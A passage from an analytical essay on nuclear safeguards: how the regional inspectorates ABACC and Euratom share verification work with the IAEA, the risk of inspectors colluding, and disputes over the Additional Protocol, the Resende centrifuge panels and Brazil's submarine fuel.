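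Marzo and colleagues reported in 2021 that the uranium under ABACC's control had tripled in 30 years and the plutonium had grown fivefold, while the number of officers had stayed the same. Inspectors spent 683 days on site in 1995 and 543 in 2024, even with the extra work at Angra. The comparison is a little unfair because in early 1995 they were still finishing the first check of both countries' stocks. Cameras and seals can also replace many visits when the new plutonium is in used fuel. But the figures would also be consistent with an inspectorate that had too few staff for its workload.

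### Would you report your neighbour's mistakes?

Inspectors in a mutual system may go easy on each other. An Argentine who reports every misplaced label at Brazil's Resende plant can expect Brazilians to be just as strict at an Argentine plant, so both sides have a reason to be lenient. The incentive can also be personal, because the inspectors work in the industry. A fuel engineer who inspects Resende in May may have a Resende engineer inspecting his own factory in September.

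These favours probably have a limit, because Argentina can safely overlook a late report but would be in danger if it overlooked a Brazilian bomb programme. If ABACC's inspectors are lenient, they are probably lenient about small things, but safeguards depend on small things. An inspector who accepts a scale that always reads slightly high, or who lets the operator choose which drums to check, may be doing a colleague a harmless favour or helping somebody hide a slow theft, and has no way of knowing which.

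ABACC has some defences against this. The secretariat chooses the inspectors for each mission from around 50 people per country, so two engineers can't easily arrange to inspect each other. The SCCC also has criteria for how often to inspect a plant, such as the type and quantity of its material and how long it would take to convert that material for a weapon. This makes it harder for a country to reward lenient treatment with fewer visits. Marzo preferred the SCCC to the IAEA's system, which he thought left too much to the inspectorate's discretion.

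The secretariat's evaluation is a further but limited check. Its officers can find arithmetic mistakes and look at the camera footage, but they can't evaluate something that an inspector saw and left out of the report. Catching such an omission requires another observer on site. The IAEA makes its own measurements in both countries, often during the same visit as the ABACC inspectors, which is probably the best protection against collusion between the two countries.

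ABACC made 15 unannounced inspections in Brazil and only two in Argentina, probably because ABACC and the IAEA have agreed to make unannounced visits to Brazil's centrifuge plants. This is some evidence against simple tit-for-tat, which would be expected to produce similar numbers on each side. Technical criteria seem to determine where the inspectors go, but the published numbers don't show how thoroughly they inspect.

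ABACC's clean record doesn't show whether its inspectors are strict. Its secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance in 2024, and there is no public record of ABACC accusing either country of a breach, after more than 3,500 inspections. Strict inspectors would produce this record if both countries were honest, but lenient ones would also produce it if the countries were careless, and perhaps even if they were cheating.

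To tell these cases apart, it would help to know how many discrepancies the inspectors found and how they resolved them, and ideally what the IAEA's inspectors found at the same plants. ABACC's annual report gives the number of seals, samples and audits but not the number of discrepancies. Marzo complains that the IAEA has never published a standard for deciding whether a regional inspectorate such as ABACC is effective.

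### Too small a circle?

Even inspectors who never trade favours may find it hard to be tough on old friends. Dunlap calls the people who run ABACC "tightly knit", and some have been there a long time. Marzo, who helped draft the SCCC in 1990, was ABACC's secretary in 2024. Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina was a director of planning and evaluation when Dunlap interviewed her in 2014 and was back in the same post in 2022. The yearly swap at the top does little about this, because the same two people exchange jobs.

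Some of the organisations that ABACC inspects have helped train its inspectors. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025). The Brazilian navy's technology centre and the state company that runs the enrichment plant at Resende were among the partners that helped run the course. It makes sense for inspectors to learn about a plant from the people who run it, but those people also get to know the inspectors and their methods.

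ABACC's officials would answer that the system works because of familiarity. An engineer who has spent ten years in a fuel factory knows where the material tends to collect and which explanations are plausible, while a stranger would have to take the operator's word. Fernández Moreno told Dunlap that trust had developed first among the two countries' engineers and technicians, and only later among their political leaders. On this view, an agency of people who didn't know each other would never have been allowed into the facilities.

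That argument is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it comes from within ABACC. Its own staff wrote the most detailed accounts of how it works, and Dunlap relied partly on interviews with two of its directors. An outsider could test both objections fairly easily by arranging for a plant to introduce a deliberate error, such as a drum labeled with the wrong weight, and seeing whether the visiting inspectors reported it. There seems to be no public record of anyone trying this at ABACC.

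## How two layers of inspectors share the work

The IAEA inspects the same plants as Euratom and ABACC, often on the same day, so a fuel factory in Germany or Brazil must satisfy two sets of inspectors. This layered inspection raises an awkward question about how far the IAEA should trust the regional inspectors.

If the IAEA simply accepted the findings of Euratom and ABACC, outsiders could complain that the regions were inspecting themselves, since both bodies belong to the countries whose plants they check. Soviet negotiators raised this objection to Euratom in the 1960s, during the talks that produced the NPT. The IAEA could avoid the objection by repeating every count and measurement, but then the regional bodies would save the IAEA no work, and operators would have to go through every check twice.

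In both regions, each inspectorate must reach an independent conclusion, meaning a finding that it can defend from evidence it has checked itself. It is harder to say how much evidence each inspectorate must check, and the two regions started from different rules.

### The 1973 bargain with Euratom

When Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members signed the NPT, they announced that any agreement with the IAEA must leave Euratom's rights and obligations as they were. The IAEA therefore had to adapt to an existing inspectorate. The result was the 1973 agreement that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193.

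Under Article 3, the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system. It must make "independent measurements and observations", but it must also take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. These requirements are in tension, because the better Euratom's system is, the less the IAEA should check. Article 4 requires all parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication" but does not define it.

A protocol attached to the agreement settles most of the details in Euratom's favour. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA the changes every month. The two bodies examine plant designs together and record an agreed result. Article 11 requires the IAEA to allow for Euratom's inspections when it decides how often, how long and how thoroughly to carry out its own. Under Articles 12 and 13, the two bodies agree an estimate of the inspection effort for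 each plant, and in normal conditions that estimate is the maximum.

The maximum applies only while Euratom meets its obligations, which include sending its reports and doing the amount of inspection it promised. If Euratom halved its visits to a plant, the maximum would lapse and a Liaison Committee of Euratom and the IAEA would have to meet as soon as possible. This seems a sensible safeguard, because the IAEA would otherwise be relying on inspections that Euratom had not carried out.

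Under Article 14, IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Euratom's inspectors, and they must watch them rather than take their own measurements wherever watching is enough for the IAEA's purposes. The exceptions are tasks that the two bodies have listed beforehand and checks that are essential, urgent and unforeseeable, so a vague suspicion about a scale would probably not qualify.

An observer can see whether a Euratom inspector takes the drum that the random list calls for, and whether the instrument gives the right reading on a reference standard. But the observer still has to rely on the inspector's measurements.

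### What Argentina and Brazil negotiated

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed their own agreement on 13 December 1991, and it came into force on 4 March 1994. The text is in the IAEA's *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), usually called the Quadripartite Agreement. Its main clause on verification, Article 2, follows Article 3 of the Euratom agreement almost word for word, including the independent measurements and the "due account". The differences are mostly in the protocol:

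| Matter | Euratom protocol, 1973 | ABACC protocol, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant designs | The two bodies examine them jointly (Art. 3) | Each body examines them (Art. 4) |
| Regional inspections | The IAEA allows for them (Art. 11) | The IAEA allows for them (Art. 12) |
| Agreed inspection effort | A maximum in normal conditions (Art. 13) | An estimate of the actual effort (Art. 13) |
| Work on site | The IAEA observes where that is enough (Art. 14) | The two bodies work jointly where feasible (Art. 1) |
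| Technical procedures | Both bodies agree them (Art. 18) | They must be compatible with the IAEA's (Art. 15) |
| Inspection records sent to the IAEA | Working papers if the IAEA attended, otherwise reports (Art. 21) | Reports on all inspections (Art. 16) |
| Samples | Both bodies sample the same batches together, unless separate sampling keeps the IAEA's effort down (Art. 22) | Both bodies sample the same items together, unless ABACC needs no sample (Art. 17) |
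| Liaison Committee | Euratom and the IAEA (Art. 25) | ABACC, the IAEA and both governments (Art. 19) |

The ABACC protocol opens by stating that ABACC and the IAEA each need to reach independent conclusions, a principle the Euratom protocol lacks.

The rule on designs probably matters more than it looks. Inspectors use the design to decide where to put cameras and where to measure, so if they overlook a pipe at this stage, they may go on overlooking it for years. When two bodies examine a design together and settle on one result, a persuasive plant engineer can mislead both at once. Two separate examinations cost more but give two chances of noticing the pipe. (Checking that the finished plant matches its design is a joint effort in both regions.)

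The ABACC protocol states no preference for having one group of inspectors watch the other. When it was signed, the IAEA and Euratom had spent three months reviewing their own arrangements, which were not working well. There is no proof that this influenced the protocol, but the IAEA's negotiators almost certainly knew about it.

### No worse than Euratom

Article 2 of the ABACC protocol requires the IAEA to treat Argentina, Brazil and ABACC at least as favourably as it treats states and regional systems whose independence and technical effectiveness are comparable to ABACC's.

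Suppose the IAEA lets a single Euratom inspector make a routine visit to a Belgian reactor on behalf of both bodies. ABACC could then ask for the same arrangement at an Argentine reactor, and the IAEA would have to agree or explain why the two cases differ.

The word "comparable" is open to dispute. Euratom has its own full-time inspectors and direct powers over companies, while ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industry, so the IAEA could argue that the two are not comparable. ABACC could reply that an Argentine inspector has more reason than a Commission official to be strict with a Brazilian plant. The protocol has no test for settling this, which gives some practical weight to Marzo's complaint that the IAEA has never published a standard for judging regional inspectorates.

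The clause can only make inspection lighter for ABACC. If the IAEA makes a concession to Euratom, ABACC can argue for the same one, which gives the IAEA a reason to be careful with concessions. The terms given to the first regional AI inspectorate would probably set a similar baseline for later ones.

### 450 days of watching

At some European plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, which officials called the observation regime. At others, the two bodies formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 paper by IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, explains that both arrangements took a lot of inspectors' time. It reports that the IAEA spent 450 inspector-days a year at one plant under the observation regime. That plant made low-enriched uranium fuel, which would have to be enriched much further before it could be used in a weapon.

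Joint teams used about 650 of the IAEA's inspector-days a year at one plant making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, and about 400 at another. Those two plants and a third together used about half of the roughly 3,000 inspector-days the IAEA spent each year in the countries covered by the agreement.

The way the agreement counts inspection partly explains this. If one inspector has access to a plant at any time during a day, for up to eight hours, that counts as a full inspector-day. An IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom colleague for an hour therefore uses as many inspector-days as one who measures drums until the evening. Observation reduces the IAEA's work at the plant, but not the number of inspector-days counted.

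The IAEA and Euratom duplicated work away from the plants too. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many. They think roughly half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing different video surveillance systems.

Duplicate samples have some value because agreement between two laboratories is more convincing than a result from one. But the IAEA must cover the whole world on a limited budget, and by 1991 both agencies had concluded that the IAEA was inspecting Euratom's members far more intensively than countries elsewhere. Inspections under the 1973 agreement involved a great deal of unnecessary duplication, even though the parties had promised to avoid it.

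### One job, one person

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended dropping both observation and joint teams. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and the European commissioner António Cardoso e Cunha signed the replacement, called the New Partnership Approach, in Brussels on 28 April 1992.

Its central rule is "one job, one person". If a drum needs weighing, one inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom weighs it, and the other body uses the result. Quality checks are supposed to give each body enough assurance to reach its own conclusion. For example, after Euratom has recorded its weights, an IAEA inspector might choose a few of the drums and reweigh them.

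Blix knew about the self-inspection objection. He told the IAEA's board in June 1992 that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA needed access to all necessary information and had to meet its own goals.

The approach covered about 40 ordinary reactors. Each would have one stocktake and three interim inspections a year, plus extra visits when used fuel left the site. A single inspector from either body could do an interim inspection. If the two bodies shared these inspections equally, the IAEA would do about 60 a year instead of 120.

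For the other 60, the IAEA would rely largely on cameras. A Euratom inspector could install or remove a sealed camera unit, and a device on the unit would identify the location. Staff from both bodies would then review the pictures together in Luxembourg. This is a reasonable substitute for a visit if nobody can interfere with the camera unnoticed, but in 1995 technicians were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems.

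Thorstensen and Chitumbo report these changes in the IAEA's effort:

| Where | Inspector-days a year before | Inspector-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| Mixed-oxide plant, not fully operating by 1995 | about 650 | about 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| All countries under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

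The New Partnership Approach does not explain all of the overall 60% fall. Two large plants had shut down. One of the mixed-oxide plants was not fully operating, and inspectors there had also stopped using a laborious scheme for tracking each mix of material through the process. The three plants in the table account for about 825 of the 1,800 inspector-days saved. The published figures do not show how much of the rest came from closures and how much from better methods.

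The German plant is the clearest case, with a cut of more than 85%. Even there, much of the reduction came from limiting inspections mainly to those the IAEA's own criteria required, and from sending one inspector on interim visits. The IAEA could have reduced the number of visits without trusting Euratom any more. The figures are therefore strong evidence that the old arrangements were wasteful, but weaker evidence of how much work a regional partner can safely take over.

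They also cover only the IAEA's effort, leaving out Euratom's inspector-days, and they don't measure whether the new approach was better or worse at catching a diversion. The authors worked for one of the two partners, though they had little obvious reason to exaggerate how wasteful its earlier inspections had been.

*Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that Euratom and the IAEA revised their approaches for the main types of plant after the IAEA finished introducing "integrated safeguards" in early 2010. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections in a country once it has concluded that all of that country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

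In June 2011, 38 years after the IAEA agreed to take due account of Euratom's system, the two bodies set up another group to find ways for the IAEA to make better use of it. The Commission was also adopting a quality management system based on the ISO 9001 standard, partly to give the IAEA confidence in its results. Such a system can show that inspectors follow their procedures, but not that a particular drum is full.

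### The same plant inspected three ways

To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose that inspecting a fuel plant takes 60 inspector-days a year if inspectors do every task once. The annual stocktake takes 40 of those days, and each of five interim visits takes four.

Under full duplication, each body does all the work, which takes 60 inspector-days per body, or 120 in total. Under observation, the regional inspectors do all the work and the IAEA sends one observer for every two of them, which adds 30 days, for a total of 90. (With one observer per inspector, observation would take as many days as full duplication.) Under shared tasks, each body does half the work and then rechecks a fifth of what the other did, which takes 36 days per body, or 72 in total.

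Suppose the plant has 200 drums, ten of which hold less uranium than their labels state. As in the earlier example from Resende, a random sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the two bodies share these measurements, the IAEA measures 25 of the 50 drums and remeasures five of its partner's 25, so it has measured 30 itself. Its chance of finding at least one of the ten from its own measurements is then about 81%.

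| Arrangement | IAEA days | Regional days | Total | Drums the IAEA measures | Chance that the IAEA's own measurements reveal a short drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50 | 95% |
| Observation | 30 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Shared tasks | 36 | 36 | 72 | 30 | 81% |

Observation looks poor here because it takes almost as many of the IAEA's days as sharing does and leaves the IAEA with no measurements of its own. But the regional body keeps its full 95%, so observation suits a region that wants to do its own inspecting.

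With shared tasks, the difference between an 81% and a 95% chance of finding a short drum depends on the partner's honesty and competence. The IAEA can reduce that dependence by rechecking more of its partner's drums. If it rechecked 15 instead of five, it would have measured 40 drums in total and would have about a 90% chance of finding a short one by itself. To reach 95% by itself, it would have to measure all 50, as it would under full duplication.

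Full duplication has one advantage that the table leaves out. If each body chose its 50 drums separately, the chance of at least one body finding a short drum would be more than 99%. If both measured the same 50, the chance would stay at 95%, but a false reading by one body would be much easier to catch. Both protocols favour sampling the same items, so they protect better against a bad measurement than against an unlucky choice of drums.

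### What could each body defend alone?

Measurements are only part of the evidence. If the IAEA had to defend its conclusion about a Brazilian plant without ABACC's help, some of its evidence would hold up better than the rest.

**Samples** would suit shared inspections well. Inspectors can open a drum once and fill separate flasks for separate laboratories, so each body gets its own result with little extra work at the plant. But both bodies must accept the method. ABACC developed a way of collecting uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, on alumina pellets, and laboratories in several countries validated it. According to ABACC, its inspectors first used the method in an inspection at an enrichment plant in 2024, while it and the IAEA were still working towards IAEA approval for routine use.

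**Accounts** are less independent. The IAEA gets the plant's figures through ABACC, although its inspectors can compare them with the ledger on site. The two bodies audit ledgers jointly, using software that ABACC developed. This saves work, but the IAEA then relies on a tool written by the organisation whose findings it is supposed to verify. An undetected error in the software would presumably affect both bodies' findings. The IAEA could guard against this by checking a few ledgers by hand or with its own program.

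**Cameras** raise the same problem. ABACC and the IAEA share most kinds of equipment, including cameras, and ABACC owns more than half of the cameras in Brazil and Argentina. An IAEA presentation on joint-use equipment lists benefits including lower costs, less trouble for operators and less radiation exposure for inspectors. It also warns that people may doubt the independence of the IAEA's conclusions and that the data may be hard to authenticate. The presentation is about sharing equipment with states and plant operators, and a regional body has less to hide than an operator does, but the IAEA still needs its own way to detect tampering with shared cameras.

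**Designs** are where ABACC and Euratom differ most, because only the South American protocol gives each body a separate examination to fall back on.

ABACC could defend most of its findings without the IAEA, because it receives the accounts directly from the two national authorities and carries out its own inspections. Euratom is in an even stronger position, since companies report to it directly. The IAEA depends on the regional bodies much more than they depend on it, which is why the protocols cover at length what the regional bodies must hand over.

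### What a second layer adds and costs

In ABACC's case, the IAEA's presence mainly protects against collusion between Argentine and Brazilian inspectors. It also gives third countries a finding from an organisation that doesn't belong to Argentina and Brazil.

When the sharing works, the IAEA saves time. It used some of the inspector-days it saved in Europe on safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where it had much more to find out. It also gets to work with people who know the plants. ABACC's inspectors are responsible for coordinating joint inspections with the IAEA, so an IAEA inspector at Resende works alongside an Argentine inspector who may have spent years in a similar plant.

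Sharing the work requires many meetings. ABACC and the IAEA held 28 technical meetings in 2024, one for every four inspections that ABACC carried out. Some of these meetings included the national authorities. The Liaison Committee and its subcommittee also met, as did the officials who coordinate the two bodies' work. The count of inspector-days excludes all these meetings because it covers only time at the plants.

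Euratom's members pay for both layers. Under the 1973 agreement, each party bears its own expenses, so the members fund the regional inspectorate as well as contributing to the IAEA. For the IAEA, a regional layer is worth having if it saves any work at all. Member states need a better reason, such as wanting control over their own industry or, in South America, wanting to see inside a neighbour's plants.

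A less visible drawback is that the two layers may grow alike. They share cameras, audit software and sampling plans, and their inspectors sometimes train together, as ABACC and IAEA inspectors did on the enrichment course in December 2025. Each of these savings is sensible by itself, but a second inspectorate is most useful when it can notice what the first one missed, and it is less likely to do so with the same instruments and training.

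The IAEA could probably cut its share of the work further without losing much, as long as it kept some instruments of its own and the regional inspectors couldn't predict which of their measurements it would repeat. If they could, repeating even a large number would give little protection, because the regional inspectors would only need to be careful with the measurements they expected to be repeated.

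## Where regional and international inspectors have disagreed

Disagreements between ABACC and the IAEA have usually been about what the IAEA's inspectors may see. Argentina and Brazil have declined the Additional Protocol. Brazil also hid its centrifuges at Resende behind panels, and is now negotiating over fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine. Each dispute is about whether ABACC's inspections are good enough for the IAEA to accept less access than it wants.

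### What the Additional Protocol adds

Ordinary safeguards mostly work on declared material, which is how Iraq could hide a weapons programme. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors ways to look for the rest:

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | No declaration | The state declares it |
| Workshops that make centrifuge parts | No declaration | The state declares where they are and the scale of their work |
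| Uranium mines | The state reports certain imports and exports of uranium | The state also declares the mines and their capacity |
| Exports of specialised nuclear equipment | No declaration | The state reports them every quarter |
| Buildings on a nuclear site | Routine inspectors go to strategic points | Inspectors may go anywhere on the site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there |

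Suppose Brazil had a workshop that made centrifuge rotors but never handled uranium. Routine inspectors would have no material to count there and so no reason to visit. Under the Additional Protocol, Brazil would have to declare the workshop, and the IAEA could compare the workshop's output with the number of centrifuges at declared plants. If the workshop had made far more rotors than those plants could use, inspectors would want to know where the rest had gone.

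ABACC has no authority to verify that Brazil and Argentina have no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (Kassenova, 2016) suggests that the two countries could one day extend ABACC's original mandate to include this.

South Korea has an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. For countries without an Additional Protocol, such as Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA draws that conclusion only about declared material.

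### Brazil's objections

Brazil's official argument is about fairness. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any tightening of the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. Kassenova doubts this is the main concern in either Brazil or Argentina. She thinks both worry more that rich countries will use non-proliferation as a reason to deny them technology, as the United States pressed suppliers to do in the 1970s and 1980s.

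The navy objects more directly. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs its nuclear programme, told Correio Braziliense that he opposes the protocol because Brazil can't negotiate over anything that compromises its defence (*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão*, 2026).

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol partly addresses the concern that inspections would expose sensitive technology. It lets a state limit what inspectors see, as long as they can still do their job. Brazil could therefore keep its centrifuges covered. But it would still have to declare which workshops make centrifuge parts and how much work they do, and its navy might want to keep that secret too.

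Argentina has more to gain than Brazil from signing an IAEA Additional Protocol, because its nuclear industry depends more on exports and a protocol would reassure customers. When Mauricio Macri became president in late 2015, some of his key advisers favoured signing. Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, objected in 2016 that acting without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built over 25 years.

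That fear seems exaggerated. An Additional Protocol has been in force for Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members since 2004, and Euratom still inspects their plants. But those countries acted together. If Argentina signed alone, the IAEA would have wider access in Argentina than in Brazil, and ABACC depends on treating both countries equally. Kassenova thought Argentina would prefer a joint decision but did not rule out Argentina signing first.

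Brazil can also point out that the supposed global standard has exceptions. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, yet supplier countries exempted it from their usual trade restrictions in 2008. Its later protocol omits most of the model text, including information on research, imports and uranium production. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory", although they do not include the protocol (nuclear-news, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’*, 2026, reposted from The New Arab). His statement makes it harder to insist that Brazil accept the protocol.

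But these exceptions show that governments sometimes accept less information than they could have had, not that ABACC does what the protocol does. In late 2026 there was still no public indication that Brazil was ready to sign the protocol, or that Argentina would sign without Brazil.

### "Pending this"

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting countries that sets guidelines for nuclear trade. It decides by consensus, so Argentina and Brazil, as members, can each block a new rule.

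Until 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines called only for restraint in selling technology for enrichment or for reprocessing used fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb. The group drafted a stricter rule under which members should sell such technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol, but Argentina and Brazil insisted that it recognise ABACC. The final text therefore also accepts a country that, "pending this", applies suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved.

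Brazil's foreign ministry described the result as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". Piet de Klerk, who chaired the group at the time, maintained the protocol was still the norm for such exports. Three specialists whom Kassenova quotes read "pending this" as expressing hope that both countries would eventually sign the protocol, or at least adopt its most important elements.

The wording supports de Klerk, because waiting for something implies that it is expected to come. In practice, Brazil got what it wanted, because the rule sets no deadline and the wait has already lasted 15 years.

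The rule is weak evidence that a regional inspectorate can replace the global standard, because it is an export guideline that two members with a veto helped to write. It also accepts ABACC only in combination with the IAEA, so even on Brazil's reading, the regional inspectors alone are not enough. Both countries already had their own enrichment technology, and the exemption probably mattered to them more for their standing than for anything they planned to buy.

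### The panels at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. It had put panels around the centrifuges, which its navy had developed, to hide a design it regarded as a commercial secret. The panels kept IAEA inspectors from seeing the machines, and by April newspapers were reporting the dispute.

ABACC had accepted the panels. It already worked with screened centrifuges at Aramar, the navy's smaller enrichment site in São Paulo state, where inspectors relied mainly on measuring the uranium that went in and came out.

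This works well for declared uranium. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235, enters the plant. If the product contains 4% and the waste 0.3%, about 111 kg of product and 889 kg of waste should come out. The uranium-235 should balance too, with 7.11 kg going in, 4.44 kg leaving in the product and 2.67 kg in the waste. An inspector can check this by weighing and sampling the cylinders, without seeing a centrifuge.

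But a panel could also hide a pipe for feeding in undeclared uranium and taking out the enriched product, and the declared accounts would still balance. Operators could also reconnect the centrifuges to enrich uranium much further than they had declared. If they started with uranium at 4%, about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90% would already be done (assuming 0.3% waste throughout).

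The IAEA therefore wanted to see the centrifuges and what was connected to them. Its inspectors visited again in October 2004, and the two sides settled in November. The centrifuges stayed covered, but the inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant opened in 2006.

This was a sensible compromise, since the connections matter more to an inspector than the design of a rotor. Unannounced visits also help, because anyone using a hidden pipe would have to remove it before the inspectors entered.

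The outcome is awkward for ABACC because it had been willing to work with less visibility than the IAEA eventually obtained. Its officers may have thought that measurements and surprise visits were enough, particularly at a site as small as Aramar. They may also have been reluctant to press Brazil over a technology it was proud of. The detailed terms are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much more the IAEA was able to see. But Resende is fairly good evidence that a second inspectorate can get access that the first one did not insist on.

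### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy wants a nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*. The NPT allows this, but inspectors can't follow the uranium to sea and may not be allowed to examine the reactor in port.

Most countries' comprehensive safeguards agreements let them withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards for a permitted military use. Argentina and Brazil's 1991 bilateral treaty instead declares propulsion, including in submarines, a peaceful application of nuclear energy. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement provides for "special procedures" while the material is used for propulsion.

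In the text that the IAEA published, Article 13 works like this:

1. Brazil tells the IAEA, through ABACC, what it intends to do. It must make clear that this breaks none of its other safeguards commitments and that the material will not go into weapons while the special procedures apply.
2. Brazil and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when the special procedures apply.
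3. Brazil keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.
4. Ordinary safeguards return as soon as the material goes to another activity.

The last paragraph of the article limits the arrangement to timing, procedure and reporting, and excludes any "approval or classified knowledge" of the activity. This creates a difficulty because the IAEA must still make its own measurements. If Brazil reported 500 kg of uranium in a reactor, the IAEA would want to check the figure, but a thorough check could reveal secrets about the fuel.

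Inspectors could perhaps measure the uranium fuel before it goes into the reactor, seal the compartment, and measure the fuel again when it comes out. How much they could conclude would depend on how long the fuel stayed inside and how closely they could examine it afterwards.

Article 13 gives ABACC little to do beyond passing on Brazil's notice, and the arrangement itself is between Brazil and the IAEA. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks, and submitted a proposal in May 2022. ABACC has taken part in the technical meetings since then, which is more than Article 13 requires. The IAEA presented its own outline, adapted to protect sensitive information, in November 2022.

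The most concrete progress has been at the prototype reactor, which the navy is building on land at Iperó in São Paulo state. Brazil gave ABACC and the IAEA updated design information in September 2024 after both had asked for it. That month the inspectors also tried out a procedure they had developed with Brazil for checking the building against its design without exposing secrets.

The same report gives a good example of what the Additional Protocol is for. In 2024 the IAEA read in the press that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarines. Because France has an Additional Protocol and Brazil does not, the IAEA wrote to France in May asking for any relevant information. France replied in October that its help, which began in 2008, concerned the conventional components, and that it would continue to report whatever its protocol required.

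Japan told the IAEA's board in November 2025 that the technical discussions had accelerated, and described a comprehensive agreement with the Additional Protocol as "the current verification standard" (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). According to Correio Braziliense, some at the IAEA also see the protocol as a way to resolve the submarine problem, which makes it harder for Brazil to keep the two disputes separate.

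As of November 2026 no country had concluded an arrangement for naval fuel, and Brazil was still negotiating, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported. The rules will have to be ready long before Brazil's submarine, because Article 13 also covers prototypes and Rabello hopes to have the reactor at Iperó running within about five years. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, puts the submarine itself 13 years behind schedule.

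It is also unclear who makes the final decision. The IAEA says it will send the finished arrangement to its board "for appropriate action", which could mean approving it or merely taking note. Australia, which is negotiating over its own submarines, supports sending the arrangement to the board and opposes any parallel process (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*).

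VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that at the November 2026 IAEA board meeting, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate. Brazil makes its own fuel, so China's complaint about transfers of nuclear material doesn't apply to it, but a demand for approval by every member state might. Governments outside the region will treat Brazil's arrangement as a precedent, whatever the regional inspectors think of it.

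### What both neighbours would rather keep private

ABACC was designed to let Argentina and Brazil watch each other. It protects other countries less if both want to keep the same things from outsiders. Argentina mainly needs to know that Brazil isn't building a bomb. Once ABACC has given it enough assurance of that, Argentina gains little from further IAEA access to Brazil, and may face pressure to accept the same access at home.

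Brazil and Argentina have often taken the same side. They secured the exception for ABACC in the suppliers' rule together, and both objected when the IAEA proposed assessing each country as a whole, using all available information, instead of looking mainly at individual plants. Brazil asked how the IAEA would use information from third parties, and whether a country's "level of cooperation" was too subjective a measure. These were reasonable questions that other governments were also asking, and Kassenova reports that the IAEA's answers met Brazil's main concerns. Grossi, one of the Argentine officials she interviewed in 2016, was then an ambassador. As head of the IAEA, he has since called for strict inspection of Brazil's submarine programme.

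This problem would remain even if every ABACC inspector were strict, because the two governments decide what the inspectors are there to look for. Chile and Uruguay have no seat on ABACC's commission, though a nuclear-powered Brazilian submarine might concern them more than it concerns Argentina. (The United States and China might similarly find that they both preferred to keep other countries out of their data centres.)

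Defenders of ABACC can fairly reply that it has kept both countries' nuclear programmes under full safeguards throughout these disputes. At Resende, the dispute was over panels inside a plant where inspectors could still measure the uranium. Brazil told the IAEA that every facility that will produce the submarine's fuel is under both ABACC and IAEA safeguards, and inspectors from both bodies already visit the prototype. The established nuclear powers don't open their naval reactors to international inspectors in this way. Moura (2024), a retired Brazilian naval officer, argues that Brazil has legitimised its programme in all the commitments it has signed.

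The reply is convincing about known plants, but it can't settle the argument over the Additional Protocol, because full safeguards on every declared plant don't rule out an undeclared one. There is no evidence that Brazil or Argentina has such a plant. But a Chilean official who wanted more assurance would have to rely on the IAEA, which has fewer ways to look for one in Brazil than in South Korea. The reply will also be harder to make about known material once Brazil's navy loads fuel into the reactor at Iperó, because special procedures will then replace some of the ordinary ones.

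## Why two rivals accepted mutual inspection, and where others did not

Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants in 1991, before either had joined the NPT. If the inspections created the trust between them, two hostile governments could start with inspections and hope that better relations would follow. If the trust came first, they would have to settle some of their quarrels before inspections had much chance of working.

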